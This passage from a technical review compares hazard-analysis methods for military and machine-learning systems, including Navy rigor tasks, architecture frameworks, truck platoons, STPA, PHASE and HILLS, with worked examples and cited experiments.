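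Both measures rest on the assumption that an algorithm gives most weight to whatever appears most often in its training data. Nagy's example is a face recogniser that is trained on few variations in noses and so handles noses badly. That is plausible for noses, but frequency is a poor guide to what a model relies on, as Naïve Bayes shows. Suppose the time of day appears in every example and has the same spread of values in all five classes. Its factor is the same for each class, so it never affects the choice. Suppose also that a flood warning appears in only one example in 50 but is 20 times as common on walking legs as on handover legs. Whenever it appears, it multiplies the odds of a walking leg over a handover leg by 20. A ranking by frequency would put the time of day at the top and the flood warning near the bottom, even though only the flood warning can affect the choice.

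The test also covers only the attributes somebody has listed. A network that recognised an animal by the snow behind it could still pass, because nobody would put snow on a list of the animal's features.

Counting attributes one by one can also miss gaps in how they combine. Half the examples might have heavy rain and half might have darkness, with no rainy nights. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, defines a measure that compares data sets by the combinations they cover. Such a check would be easy for the planner's classifier. If its 17 attributes have two values each, there are 136 pairs of attributes and 544 possible pairs of values. A set of 15,000 examples could cover each pair of values many times, but it could not cover all 131,072 combinations of the 17 attributes.

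Even good coverage is indirect evidence. In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, a project led by the US Army, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that nobody can fully judge a data set without looking at how the trained model performs. They list measures that Nagy's tests lack, such as how far the recorded values and labels differ from the true ones. They also describe deliberately degrading a data set to a chosen level of quality and measuring how much worse the model performs. For rainfall, a tester would delete the figure from more and more of the examples and record when the classifier starts picking the wrong tables.

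The same project searched directly for failures in a trained network that steers one simulated car behind another. The search found movements by the leading car that caused the following car to hit it, and others that caused the following car to leave the road. It also produced some false positives, which were unwanted turns in situations that the simulation could never reach, so an engineer still had to sort through the results. Counting attributes in the training data would not have revealed the collisions. Nagy's table of success rates is closer to the kind of evidence this search produced than the alignment test is.

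### What "down to the code" came to mean

Nagy and Sivapragasam describe their analysis as running from the operational view through the systems view to the algorithm's code. At the code level, though, the analyst mostly examines data. Nagy counts checking the training set as part of examining the code because, he explains, the training data create the weights and structures of the deployed software. The analysis therefore ends at a property of the data, such as 750 examples without a rainfall figure.

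A requirement on the training examples is very nearly a requirement on the Naïve Bayes classifier, because each number in the classifier is a ratio of counts from those examples. Two image networks trained on the same pictures can make different mistakes, so a requirement on the pictures only loosely restricts what a network does. The team's tasks apply to both components, but they support much weaker conclusions about the network.

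Nagy expects surprises in any war, and writes that a model is by definition not trained to handle them. He also warns that training on many variations may make a model easier to fool. For example, a phone trained to recognise its owner in a headband may also mistake more people for its owner. He asks developers to analyse this trade-off, but offers no way to measure it.

There is also no evidence yet that the tasks make anything safer. The robots are fictional, so they have had no accidents and produced no field data, and Nagy's papers do not compare a classifier built with the tasks to one built without them. Two teams could run that comparison without real robots by building the classifier from the same simulator, with only one team following the fourteen tasks. An outsider could then test both versions with lost messages, outdated weather data and correlated errors that neither team had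 seen. If both versions picked the wrong table equally often, the tasks would have added paperwork with little or no safety benefit.

The Navy has kept some interest in the approach. Nagy contributed to *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), a September 2024 talk from a naval research centre. The talk presented levels of confidence and rigor tasks alongside a separate method for building a safety argument about a learned component. The argument would help a commander judge whether a model suits the place where it will operate, and the level of rigor would help the commander judge whether it deserves enough confidence for the mission. The talk raised the question of whether weak rigor would undermine the argument, but the slides include no answer.

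A month later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, described a Defense Acquisition University course that teaches engineers to identify evidence that a programme has completed its "AI Level of Rigor" tasks. The course also covers a criticality index for learned functions, which was unfinished in the Air Force's 2021 draft of the standard. DeLuca and Vega do not say whose tasks the course uses. If the tasks are Nagy's 2022 versions, students will need to know that a programme can complete all those at level 2 without comparing its finished training set with the ranking it asked for.

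## Whether architecture diagrams hold what a hazard analysis needs

The Navy team invented its own mission, so it could fill in anything its operational and systems views left out. On a real programme, the safety analyst usually gets these views from an architect who drew them for other purposes. If the diagrams have no place for a cause of accidents, the analyst can miss it throughout the flow-down, and the trace from hazard to code will still look complete.

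### Ten views and six kinds of cause

Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, looked for such gaps in MODAF, the British counterpart of DoDAF. They reviewed the literature on more than 30 safety topics and sorted the causes they found into six kinds. Then they picked five operational and five systems views of the sort that analysts use to find hazards. For each view, they took the types of object it can contain from the MODAF handbook and judged whether these could represent each kind of cause. The SV-1, which maps the interactions between resources, can show how many people staff a post but not their state of mind, so Leong and colleagues marked human causes as partly represented in that view.

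Adding up their marks gives these totals out of ten views:

| Kind of cause | Example | Represented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | An overconfident operator | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Organisation | Poor supervision | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Technology | Incompatible hardware | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Process | A delayed step | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Information | An incomplete specification | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment | Bad weather | 0 | 2 | 8 |

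Leong and colleagues conclude that no single view represents every kind of cause. Analysts can combine views, and at least two views represent each of four of the six kinds, but none of the ten views fully represents the other two, human and environmental causes. The Patriot crew's habit of trusting the screen would have been hard to record in any view, and fog on a supply route would be hard to record in most.

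The marks are one team's judgement of what a handbook allows. Real diagrams could contain less of what a hazard analysis needs, since architects often leave out things they are allowed to include. They could also contain more, if someone has added information such as the weather in a note.

The team also used the six kinds as a checklist on a published hazard analysis of an aircraft braking after landing. That analysis starts from a tree of functions, much like the SV-4 view, so they expected it to be weak on people, organisations and surroundings. They found three causes that were not obvious in it: a distracted pilot, ground crews without enough emergency training, and water on the runway that stops the automatic brakes from sensing touchdown. The published analysis listed wet runways as a condition, but not how the water affects the sensor.

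The aircraft's designers can't settle the question about ground crews because they don't know who the crews will be. Leong and colleagues want them to record it as uncertain until someone knows the answer. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) proposes a way to do this in SysML, a common language for system diagrams. Engineers mark an element as uncertain and trace it to the relevant tests, though for now the quality of the result depends heavily on manual review.

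### Hazards between trucks that work as built

Some hazards exist only between systems. In *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to Perform Hazard Analysis*, Kihlström, Hause and Fröberg (2023) look for such hazards in a platoon, a convoy in which trucks follow a lead truck more closely than adaptive cruise control would allow. The trucks have different makers and owners, and they can join or leave the platoon on the road.

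The analysis begins with a UAF diagram of the capabilities a platoon needs. A second diagram shows what influences the trucks, including weather, the road, other traffic and a possible regional control body. A third shows the messages and commands that pass between them. The main diagram is a state machine with the conditions for a truck to change roles, such as from applicant to follower or from follower to leader. A sequence chart then shows, message by message, how a truck joins the platoon.

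Kihlström and colleagues add two kinds of table to these diagrams. One describes each hazard, including the failure or operating mode and the situation in which the hazard arises. The other gives each hazard a safety goal, a requirement that prevents the hazard as long as the platoon meets it. The researchers leave faults inside a single truck to that truck's own hazard analysis. They find nine hazards by going through the state machine one activity at a time and asking what could go wrong between the leader and the other trucks.

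One of the hazards can arise even when every truck is working as its maker intended. On a 200-metre climb, a truck that can hold 25 metres per second reaches the top in 8 seconds. A truck behind it that can hold only 20 metres per second has by then covered 160 metres, so a 40-metre gap has opened and a car may pull into it. The safety goal requires the leader to be able to close the gap, dissolve all or part of the platoon, or split it in two, with the truck behind the gap leading the second half.

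Another hazard arises when the leader misjudges a truck that requests to join the platoon. Suppose the truck reports that it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, which its owner measured with an empty trailer, but today it is loaded and can manage only 4. From 25 metres per second, the truck ahead stops in 52 metres and the joining truck needs 78. Platoons are meant to keep gaps short, but these two trucks will collide unless the gap is at least 26 metres, even if both brake at the same instant.

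The state machine helps raise these questions because it forces the analyst to consider every change of role, but the answers still come from outside it. Kihlström and colleagues knew about the gap on the hill because they had calculated how much engine power a 60-tonne truck needs on a slope. Their platoon tables also leave out the severity ratings that would show which hazards to deal with first. Hause, Kihlström and Fröberg (2023) list simulating the model as future work in their conference slides, *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to perform hazard analysis*, so they had not yet checked whether the platoon could meet its safety goals. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) had already proposed simulation for this problem because the sequences that lead to accidents between systems are so many and so complex.

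A list of hazard types can help an analyst check for omissions. Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, takes one from Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Applied to the platoon, it might give the following:

| Type | Source of the hazard | Platoon example |
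|---|---|---|
| Reconfiguration | A change in the group | The platoon splits just as a car moves in |
| Interface | A transfer over a designed connection | A truck sends the wrong braking figure |
| Proximity | A transfer by any other route | Spray from one truck covers the next one's camera |
| Resource | Too little of something shared | A crowded radio channel delays a brake command |
| Interoperability | A message the receiver misreads | One make measures gaps from the bumper, another from the aerial |

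Proximity hazards are the hardest to find in an architecture. An interface diagram shows only the connections somebody designed, so it omits unintended effects such as the spray. The platoon's diagram of influences gives the analyst a better chance of finding these hazards because it includes an arrow from the weather to the trucks.

### Keeping the hazards in the design model

Kihlström and colleagues store their hazard table in the same computer model as the diagrams. In such a model, a brake command is a single database entry, and every diagram or table that includes the command uses that entry. If an engineer changes the command's time limit, the hazard table shows the new limit. An analyst who works in a separate spreadsheet has to copy the design by hand. The analysis is then accurate only for the version copied, as Shefa and Topcu (2025) point out in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional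 Safety Analysis Methods*.

*Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE)*, Fratrik's 2023 talk on safety work for self-driving ground vehicles, describes how the contractor Edge Case Defense built its own hazard records for the US military standard. It did so because the usual modelling software had safety add-ons based on civil standards but no ready-made records for the military one. Each record links a hazard to its causes, mishaps and mitigations.

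In Fratrik's example, an autonomous vehicle first runs with a safety driver who can press an emergency stop. In the next development cycle, the designers want to replace the driver with automatic obstacle detection and more reliable execution of commands. The analyst queries the model for every hazard analysis linked to the emergency stop and reconsiders each one. The query might reveal a hazard unrelated to obstacles, such as a stuck throttle, that the driver could have handled but the new detector can't. The same links help after an accident in service, when the analyst would otherwise have to search hundreds or thousands of lines for the relevant hazard.

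The firm had built the method on example systems and was only starting to apply it to real ones, so this falls short of a record of programme experience. The firm found the links between analyses promising but was unsure whether fault trees were any better in the model than in a dedicated tool.

*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a query works. The team used language models to generate linked design models of an underwater vehicle from its requirements. Each link stores a fingerprint of the requirement's text. When the text changes, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the software follows the links to list the affected parts of the design. The team changed 18 behaviour requirements in each of ten runs, and the software identified exactly the right part every time with all three language models tested. Tracing a different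 change by hand took six engineers between 35 and 62 minutes, while checking the software's answer took about a minute.

The perfect score covers only changes for which links existed. With two of the language models, a third of the requirements had no link to the vehicle's behaviour model, because the software linked the transitions between states but not the states, variables or constants. An engineer who changed one of those constants, the minimum safe distance, and ran the query on the behaviour model would apparently get an empty list, which looks the same as a finding that the change affects nothing. Edits that engineers make directly to the generated models also don't carry back to the requirements.

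Functional hazard analysis, which the military standard and the Navy exercise depend on, has had little of this attention. Shefa and Topcu reviewed work on putting safety analyses into design models and found four approaches. All four handled failure modes and effects analysis, but only the most laborious, in which engineers add safety information to ordinary diagrams by hand, handled functional hazard analysis. They found no common standard, and people still had to check the results. They warn that a model crowded with safety data can become hard for designers to read.

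### What to add for a learned component

None of these models contains much about learning, although Kihlström and colleagues expect the platoon's leader to need it. In *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (2024), Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues from the non-profit research organisation MITRE worked out what to add. They inserted an AI planner into an Army model of an autonomous ground vehicle and revised the diagrams around it.

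Block diagrams show which data enter and leave the AI component and which other parts receive its output. Activity diagrams separate the steps people perform from those the AI performs, and can also show how the developers retrain it. A label on the component records the type of model, its training data set and any data it has taken in since deployment. Parametric diagrams, which hold numerical limits, give the acceptable range of outputs and the conditions in which the system must work. The team also mapped the SysML diagrams to their DoDAF and UAF equivalents, so a programme can use the advice in either framework.

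The parametric diagrams partly fill the gap that Leong and colleagues found for the environment. If the supply truck's diagram requires it to work in light as low as 1 lux, about as dark as deep twilight, a tester can look for training pictures that dark. But this works only if someone recorded the light level with each picture, and only for conditions that someone thought to put in the diagram.

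Setting the limit on a component's errors is harder. Reeder (2023), also at MITRE, calls defining minimal requirements for AI components "more art than science", because the rest of the system may either absorb their errors or pass them on. For example, one network might miss a person in 2 per cent of video frames, at random, while another misses only 1 per cent of people but misses them in every frame. If the truck brakes whenever the network detects someone in any of ten successive frames, the first network will almost never miss a person in all ten, but the second will miss one person in 100. An analyst who passed down a simple limit on missed frames would choose the second network because it scores better, even though it is more dangerous.

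Pomales and colleagues designed their additions to help testers, so a safety analyst would still have to attach the hazards. They had not yet measured whether the additions help testers. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, says test results should go back to the people who plan how the system will be used. The operational view may therefore have to change after the analyst has started working down from it.

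### Where the machine hands over to a person

Activity diagrams can also help with the human causes that the ten views mostly miss. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) starts from a diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each lane shows a repeated cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. Wherever an arrow crosses from one lane to the other, the analyst asks two sets of questions.

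One set concerns the machine's output:

- How often is it acceptable?
- Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- How does the machine handle and report uncertainty?
- Does it get worse gradually near the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

The other set covers whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, uses it wrongly, abuses it or ignores it. The analyst then makes each failure specific to the system and traces its causes back and its effects forward through the diagram.

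The example is an imaginary AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It was prompted by a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft short of fuel missed a chance to land earlier because the controller was overloaded. An analyst examining the arrow where the AI recommends a new landing order might find that the recommendation keeps changing, or that the controller can't understand it in time. The analyst then traces forward to possible effects, such as the controller starting to ignore the AI or accepting advice without understanding it, and back to possible causes, such as unusual data or an output that small changes can flip.

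For instance, two landing orders might have expected delays of 4.0 and 4.1 minutes, and each radar update might reverse their ranking. The designers could make the AI keep its first recommendation unless another becomes better by at least a minute. The controller then has time to read it, though the recommended order will occasionally be slightly worse than the best one available.

The same questions would help in analysing the Navy's delivery robots. At the arrow where the image network shows the operator a "97 per cent match", the question about uncertainty would lead the analyst to ask whether 97 per cent of such matches are correct. The question about use would lead the analyst to consider whether the operator might approve every match above 95 per cent. The Navy's form has a question about why a function needs autonomy, but none about how a particular operator might misread a particular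 number.

Most of the benefit comes from the questions, since the arrow only marks where to ask them. Larwood and colleagues describe the questions as incomplete and offer no fixed procedure for tracing a failure through the diagram. They haven't tried the method on a real system or compared it with a conventional human factors study. The analysis would still miss a controller's fatigue or a staff shortage unless someone raised it.

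### Systems that join later and models that others retrain

The platoon's state machine already allows trucks to join and leave, provided they follow the common rules. The order of the trucks matters, because one with a weak engine opens a gap only when it follows one with a stronger engine. Five makes of truck in six places therefore give 15,625 possible line-ups, too many to analyse separately. It is more practical to set conditions for joining, such as a minimum braking performance, and analyse the platoon on the assumption that every truck meets them.

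That assumption depends on organisations the analyst doesn't control. Axelsson reports that owners are often reluctant to share details of their systems for commercial reasons, so analysts either guess or wait until it is too late to influence the design. In a military coalition, secrecy is likely to make this worse. A new ally's vehicle may use the right radio protocol and still behave in a way the joining conditions don't cover, such as stopping when it loses its satellite signal. A diagram can't include the vehicle until someone knows it is coming and how it behaves.

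Retraining is harder to notice, because the system has already joined. Suppose a truck maker retrains its obstacle detector to detect pedestrians better at night, but the new version makes the truck brake for shadows once every 10,000 kilometres instead of once every 100,000. For a truck driving alone, this may be a good trade-off. In a platoon, each false alarm causes an emergency stop with another truck close behind. The truck still sends the same messages and passes the same brake test, so every diagram of the platoon remains correct.

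A query like the one Wei and colleagues built would not reveal the change, because it looks for altered requirements and the maker altered only the weights. The label proposed by Pomales and colleagues could reveal it if the maker updated the label and the platoon's analyst had access to it. Even then, the analyst would not learn about the shadows from the name of a new data set. The maker would have to repeat the tests that matter to the platoon, and it may not know about those tests.

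Axelsson suggests monitoring the systems in use. Each would report data relevant to the hazards, and software would compare the data with the original analysis's assumptions and raise an alarm if they differed. Fifty trucks that each drive 500 kilometres a day cover 25,000 kilometres a day in total. They would have one false stop every four days at the old rate and ten every four days at the new rate, so the alarm could sound within days. But if retraining also made the detector miss a type of pedestrian that appears once in 10 million kilometres, the fleet would drive for 400 days on average before the first miss, which could cause an accident.

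Monitoring also helps only if the owners can act on the alarm. Axelsson thinks they would have to update their systems much faster than they could in 2020, and he left the idea for future research to test. In the meantime, a platoon could refuse any truck whose software version it has not approved. This would keep out the retrained detector until someone had tested it with other trucks, but it would also keep out a truck whose maker had just fixed a dangerous fault.

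## Two other hazard methods applied to learned components

A platoon truck that brakes for a shadow can cause a collision even though its brakes, radio and messages all meet the platoon's rules. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. She writes in *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Mutuel's Army command plans to add STPA to its software safety process. Another method, HILLS, adapts a technique from chemical plants, where teams use short "guide words" to think of ways a process could go wrong. HILLS applies these words even to the layers inside a neural network, which the Navy's exercise did not reach.

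### Leveson's objection to dividing a system into functions

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which every component did what its designers intended. When the legs unfolded as planned during the descent, the vibration triggered sensors in the footpads. The sensors sent the computer a brief signal, and the computer shut down the engines, as its specification required. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

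An engineer who checked "unfold the legs", "sense the ground" and "stop the engines on landing" one at a time could have approved all three. A presentation hosted by AVIATE (2024) at the University of Illinois lists the conditions under which engineers can safely examine a system in pieces. For example, each piece must behave the same alone as it does in the whole system, and it must be enough to examine interactions two at a time. The image network in the Navy's delivery robots fails the first condition, because it is far more likely to pick a stranger when a robot arrives late and has missed the recipient.

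The objection has less force against a careful functional hazard analysis. An analyst who considered how "stop the engines" could go wrong would include stopping them too early and would grade that failure as catastrophic. But the analysis could still miss the cause, because nothing on the form would direct the analyst to the legs, which belong to another subsystem and worked correctly.

### Commands, feedback and beliefs

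STPA has four steps, which an analyst might apply to the delivery robots as follows.

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss is a stranger's death. The hazard is that a robot lets go of its package in front of someone other than the recipient.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The diagram shows each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. The operator approves or cancels a delivery, the robot's software opens the gripper, and pictures travel back to the operator's screen. Each controller also has a "process model", meaning its beliefs about what it controls.
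3. *Find the unsafe commands.* The analyst considers four possibilities for each command: a controller does not give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.
4. *Work out how each unsafe command could come about.* These explanations are called loss scenarios, and the analyst uses them to write safety requirements.

Suppose the operator's screen shows pictures that are four seconds old. The operator sees the recipient and approves the delivery, but the recipient has since walked off and a stranger has stepped forward. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 6 metres in four seconds. The camera, the radio link and the image network may all meet their specifications, and the operator judged the picture correctly. The analyst could then require the robot to reject any approval based on a picture more than half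 a second old.

The possibilities in the third step resemble the four failures that the US military's software guide lists for a function. The main difference is that an STPA analyst also records the situation in which a command is dangerous and what the controller believed at the time. The Navy's form for the image network has no column for the operator's beliefs.

### A system that reads weekly reports

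*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) applies the four steps to software at the Aerospace Corporation, which supports US space programmes. The software reads managers' weekly reports and looks for problems that affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. One language model flags paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares the flagged risks across customers, and a person reviews those that score at least 65 per cent for similarity. The losses in this analysis are missed risks, leaked data, unmet customer needs and wasted money, so it tests the method on a learned system that is not lethal.

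Crombie and Byrne found 13 control structures. In one, the chief engineer's office tells managers to report bad news and receives counts of the negative items they report. In another, a developer sets the criteria for tuning a model and receives the training results. The structure involving the managers contains no software, but it covers the simplest way to miss a risk, which is that nobody writes it down. An analyst who began with the functions of the two language models could easily have overlooked this structure.

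The loss scenarios fall into six groups:

| Source of the problem | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|
| Faulty decision rule, unsafe input from another controller, or failed controller | 39 |
| Controller's wrong beliefs about what it controls | 19 |
| Inadequate feedback | 25 |
| Command not carried out | 23 |
| Command carried out improperly | 33 |
| The process under control | 30 |

The slides give a total of 69 for the first three groups, but these add up to 83, possibly because some scenarios belong to more than one group. The other three groups add up to 86, as the slides state.

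These counts are a poor measure of how much danger the analysts found. The 39 scenarios in the top row come from applying three standard causes to each of the 13 structures, so a more detailed diagram would have produced more. Crombie and Byrne don't report how many scenarios the company already knew about, or whether the software missed fewer risks afterwards.

They proposed over 100 mitigations, many of them about management, such as peer reviews, staffing and maintenance plans. They single out choosing suitable training data and monitoring the data that enter the model as specific to AI. As in the Navy's exercise, the analysis stops at the data and the performance criteria, so an analyst can trace a missed risk to a badly chosen tuning criterion but not to anything inside the model.

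Crombie and Byrne had also begun to analyse a neural network that helps track objects in space by looking for faint ones in infrared images. The design included monitors on the network's inputs and outputs. The analysis showed that developers would need tools to examine the monitors' statistics and the images.

### Adapting the method to machine learning

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) investigated how much STPA has to change for machine learning. They analysed a regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), keeps STPA's four steps but changes how analysts carry them out.

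In the first step, analysts consider deaths and injuries as well as other losses, such as loss of privacy or creativity. They also draw the system's boundaries around the work of developing and using a model. Drawing them around the model alone would be less useful, because developers control the model's data and design but not what it learns.

In the second step, a component's role can change. The sepsis alarm is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls them. The Patriot's label had a similar role because the crew had almost no other information. An analyst who drew the label as a controller would have had to ask who could overrule it and with what information.

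The third step needed little change. In the fourth, Rismani and colleagues add scenarios in which a model's abilities change after retraining or wider use and the safeguards do not keep up. Such scenarios could help in analyzing the retrained truck in the platoon. If the analyst drew the truck's maker as a controller that issues new versions of the detector, the diagram would show that the maker receives no feedback about false stops in platoons.

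The guideline also helps an analyst trace a harm to the people who can prevent it. After a wrong diagnosis, the analyst can use the control diagram to check whether the problem began with the training data, the model or a doctor who misunderstood the alarm. This is useful for assigning responsibility, but the analysis of the model stops at a general cause such as a training deficiency.

One researcher carried out all three analyses, and the other two reviewed them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's views affect the result and suggest that several people compare their lists. The work also takes time. The insulin study involved monthly meetings over eight months, and the storyboard study needed eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. In an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 machine learning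 practitioners about STPA and failure modes and effects analysis. They concluded that both methods could usefully structure risk assessment but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

### Guide words from the vehicle to the network's layers

HILLS is based on the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. In a HAZOP, a team of experts divides a plant into parts and combines guide words with properties of each part. Each combination is called a deviation. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", meaning that a pipe delivers nothing. The team then looks for each deviation's causes, consequences and remedies.

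Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, apply guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the layers inside the network. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. The guide word "wrong" appears at all three levels:

| Level | Deviation | Possible cause | Remedy |
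|---|---|---|---|
| System | Wrong value in transmitted data | Hardware breakdown | Monitor the hardware |
| Development | Wrong hyperparameter setting | Developer's mistake | Check that the setting is sensible |
| Network | Wrong extraction of features | Wrong hyperparameter setting | Use explanation tools to locate the fault |

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose themselves, such as how far each training step changes the weights. The development and network rows form a plausible chain in which a developer chooses an unsuitable hyperparameter, the layers extract the wrong features and the network misclassifies what is in the camera image. At the system level, Qi and colleagues list misclassification among the causes of a crash or a failure to turn away from an obstacle, so an analyst can follow the chain up to a mishap.

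The system row in the table has little to do with this chain, even though it contains the same guide word. Qi and colleagues treat a shared guide word as a sign that two deviations may be connected, and suggest that the higher-level deviation may be the main cause of the lower-level one. That is sometimes reasonable, since a damaged picture can make the layers extract the wrong features. But a hardware fault at sea can't explain a setting that a developer chose months earlier. Qi and colleagues accept that experts choose guide words subjectively and that their rule works only when the words are identical. They also sketch a way to link the levels with probabilities, but they use illustrative figures and leave its practical use as an open problem.

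The published examples apply the guide word "no" at the system and development levels but not to the network's layers, perhaps because a working layer always produces some numbers, even if they are useless. At the system level, a camera that sends no data can leave the vehicle taking no action while the current pushes it off course. At the development level, "no localisation" means the vehicle loses its estimate of its position.

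The lowest-level entries cover details such as the number of layers, the size of the window that scans the image, and "pooling", in which a layer condenses neighbouring values into one. Developers choose all of these, so a reviewer can check them.

Suppose the network has five pooling steps, each halving the picture's width and height. One cell in the final grid then covers 32 by 32 pixels of the original. If the camera is 640 pixels wide and has a 60-degree view, a 30-centimetre marker on the dock is about 33 pixels wide at 5 metres but only 8 at 20 metres. The reviewer has good reason to suspect that the network will miss the marker at 20 metres and can ask for test pictures taken at that distance.

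The calculation doesn't prove that the network will miss the marker, because the network stores many numbers for each cell and may preserve enough detail. Two networks with the same layers and settings can also have different weights, so one might find the marker and the other might not, even though an analysis of their layers would be identical. At its lowest level, HILLS can establish that a design choice is a plausible cause of errors and suggest what to test, but not whether a particular trained network will recognise the dock.

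Qi and colleagues assume that higher-level remedies are easier, so they advise teams to begin at the system level and stop once they have dealt with every hazard. For example, an acoustic guidance system could help the vehicle when the camera fails. The Navy similarly advises putting a lock or an operator around a network that nobody can analyse.

Some of the same researchers later added these levels to STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that used STPA on learning systems. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none looked inside the learned component. The researchers' extended version, DeepSTPA, treats developers as controllers, so leaving a goal out of a learned brake's reward function counts as an unsafe command. They rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA "partial" at identifying hazards, but rated DeepSTPA's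 cost high and STPA's low. These ratings are weak evidence that DeepSTPA works better, because the researchers were rating their own method and gave no counts of hazards or hours.

### The three methods on the delivery robots

STPA also demands experience. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, say that a team typically needs an expert facilitator, usually someone who has spent years leading large STPA projects. Applied to the Navy's robots, functional flow-down, STPA with the PHASE guideline, and HILLS would probably compare as follows:

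| | Functional flow-down | STPA with PHASE | HILLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to find | A network that accepts a stranger, and how serious that is | An operator who approves an old picture; retraining that operators don't know about | Wrongly labelled training pictures; layers that may discard small details |
| Likely to miss | What the operator believes | Flaws in the network's design | Pressure on the operator; conflicts between organisations |
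| Main cost | Military forms plus extra tasks for AI | Meetings with many teams and an expert facilitator | Experts in both robots and machine learning, at three levels |
| Where it stops | Training data and test results | Data, tuning criteria and use | Design and settings of the layers |

The table shows what each method prompts an analyst to look for, but the methods overlap, and a good analyst could find most of these problems with any of them. HILLS examines the network in the most detail, but the team would still learn more about whether the robot confuses two people from test pictures than from the network's layers. STPA is the most promising of the three for the problem of the operator seeing an old picture, because its diagram includes both the picture's route to the screen and the approval's route back.

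### Experiments and side-by-side trials

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups wrote and sorted them by type.

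| Method | Average share of the requirements reported | Average share of types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced nearly twice as many requirements as fault trees and took about a third longer. Per minute, it still produced roughly 45 per cent more requirements than fault trees and 10 per cent more than failure modes and effects analysis. The groups had a two-hour limit, so those using STPA may have run out of time.

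The experiment's results are less decisive than they look. Each method produced only three group lists, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers had no independent list of the requirements a good analysis should find. They divided each method's count by the number that all the methods together reported, so a group could score well by writing many trivial requirements. None of the systems contained a learned component, and the experiment did not include functional hazard analysis or HAZOP.

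*A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) applies STPA to warnings on the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter, and compares the results with an existing functional hazard analysis. For the electrical and flight control systems, STPA identified all the hazards in the earlier analysis, along with additional causes.

One of these involved the system that keeps ice off the rotor blades. If a main generator fails, the system needs power from an auxiliary unit, and the earlier analysis listed chafing as something that could stop this unit from starting. Abrecht and colleagues found that the crew might also acknowledge the generator warning before they needed de-icing, then not switch on the auxiliary generator when ice became a danger. A second warning might prevent this, but better hardware would not.

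The researchers, who included Leveson, don't report how many extra causes they found. They say the two analyses differed too much in focus to compare all the results one to one. Their method doesn't assign a severity or probability to each hazard, so a programme that used it alone would lack part of what the military standard requires for grading.

The methods can work together, though. STPA analysts rank accidents by severity, and their diagram shows who could intervene and with what information. An assessor choosing the control category for the delivery robots could see from the diagram that the operator has only the robot's own camera picture.

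The evaluation for the Federal Aviation Administration involved about 20 specialists from aviation authorities and NASA. They learned STPA, applied it to real systems and compared their findings with those of standard methods and with past safety events. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the specialists found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked, and all who answered the survey said STPA added value. The report mainly gives survey answers and does not count the hazards each method found or missed. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

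### The case for improving functional analysis

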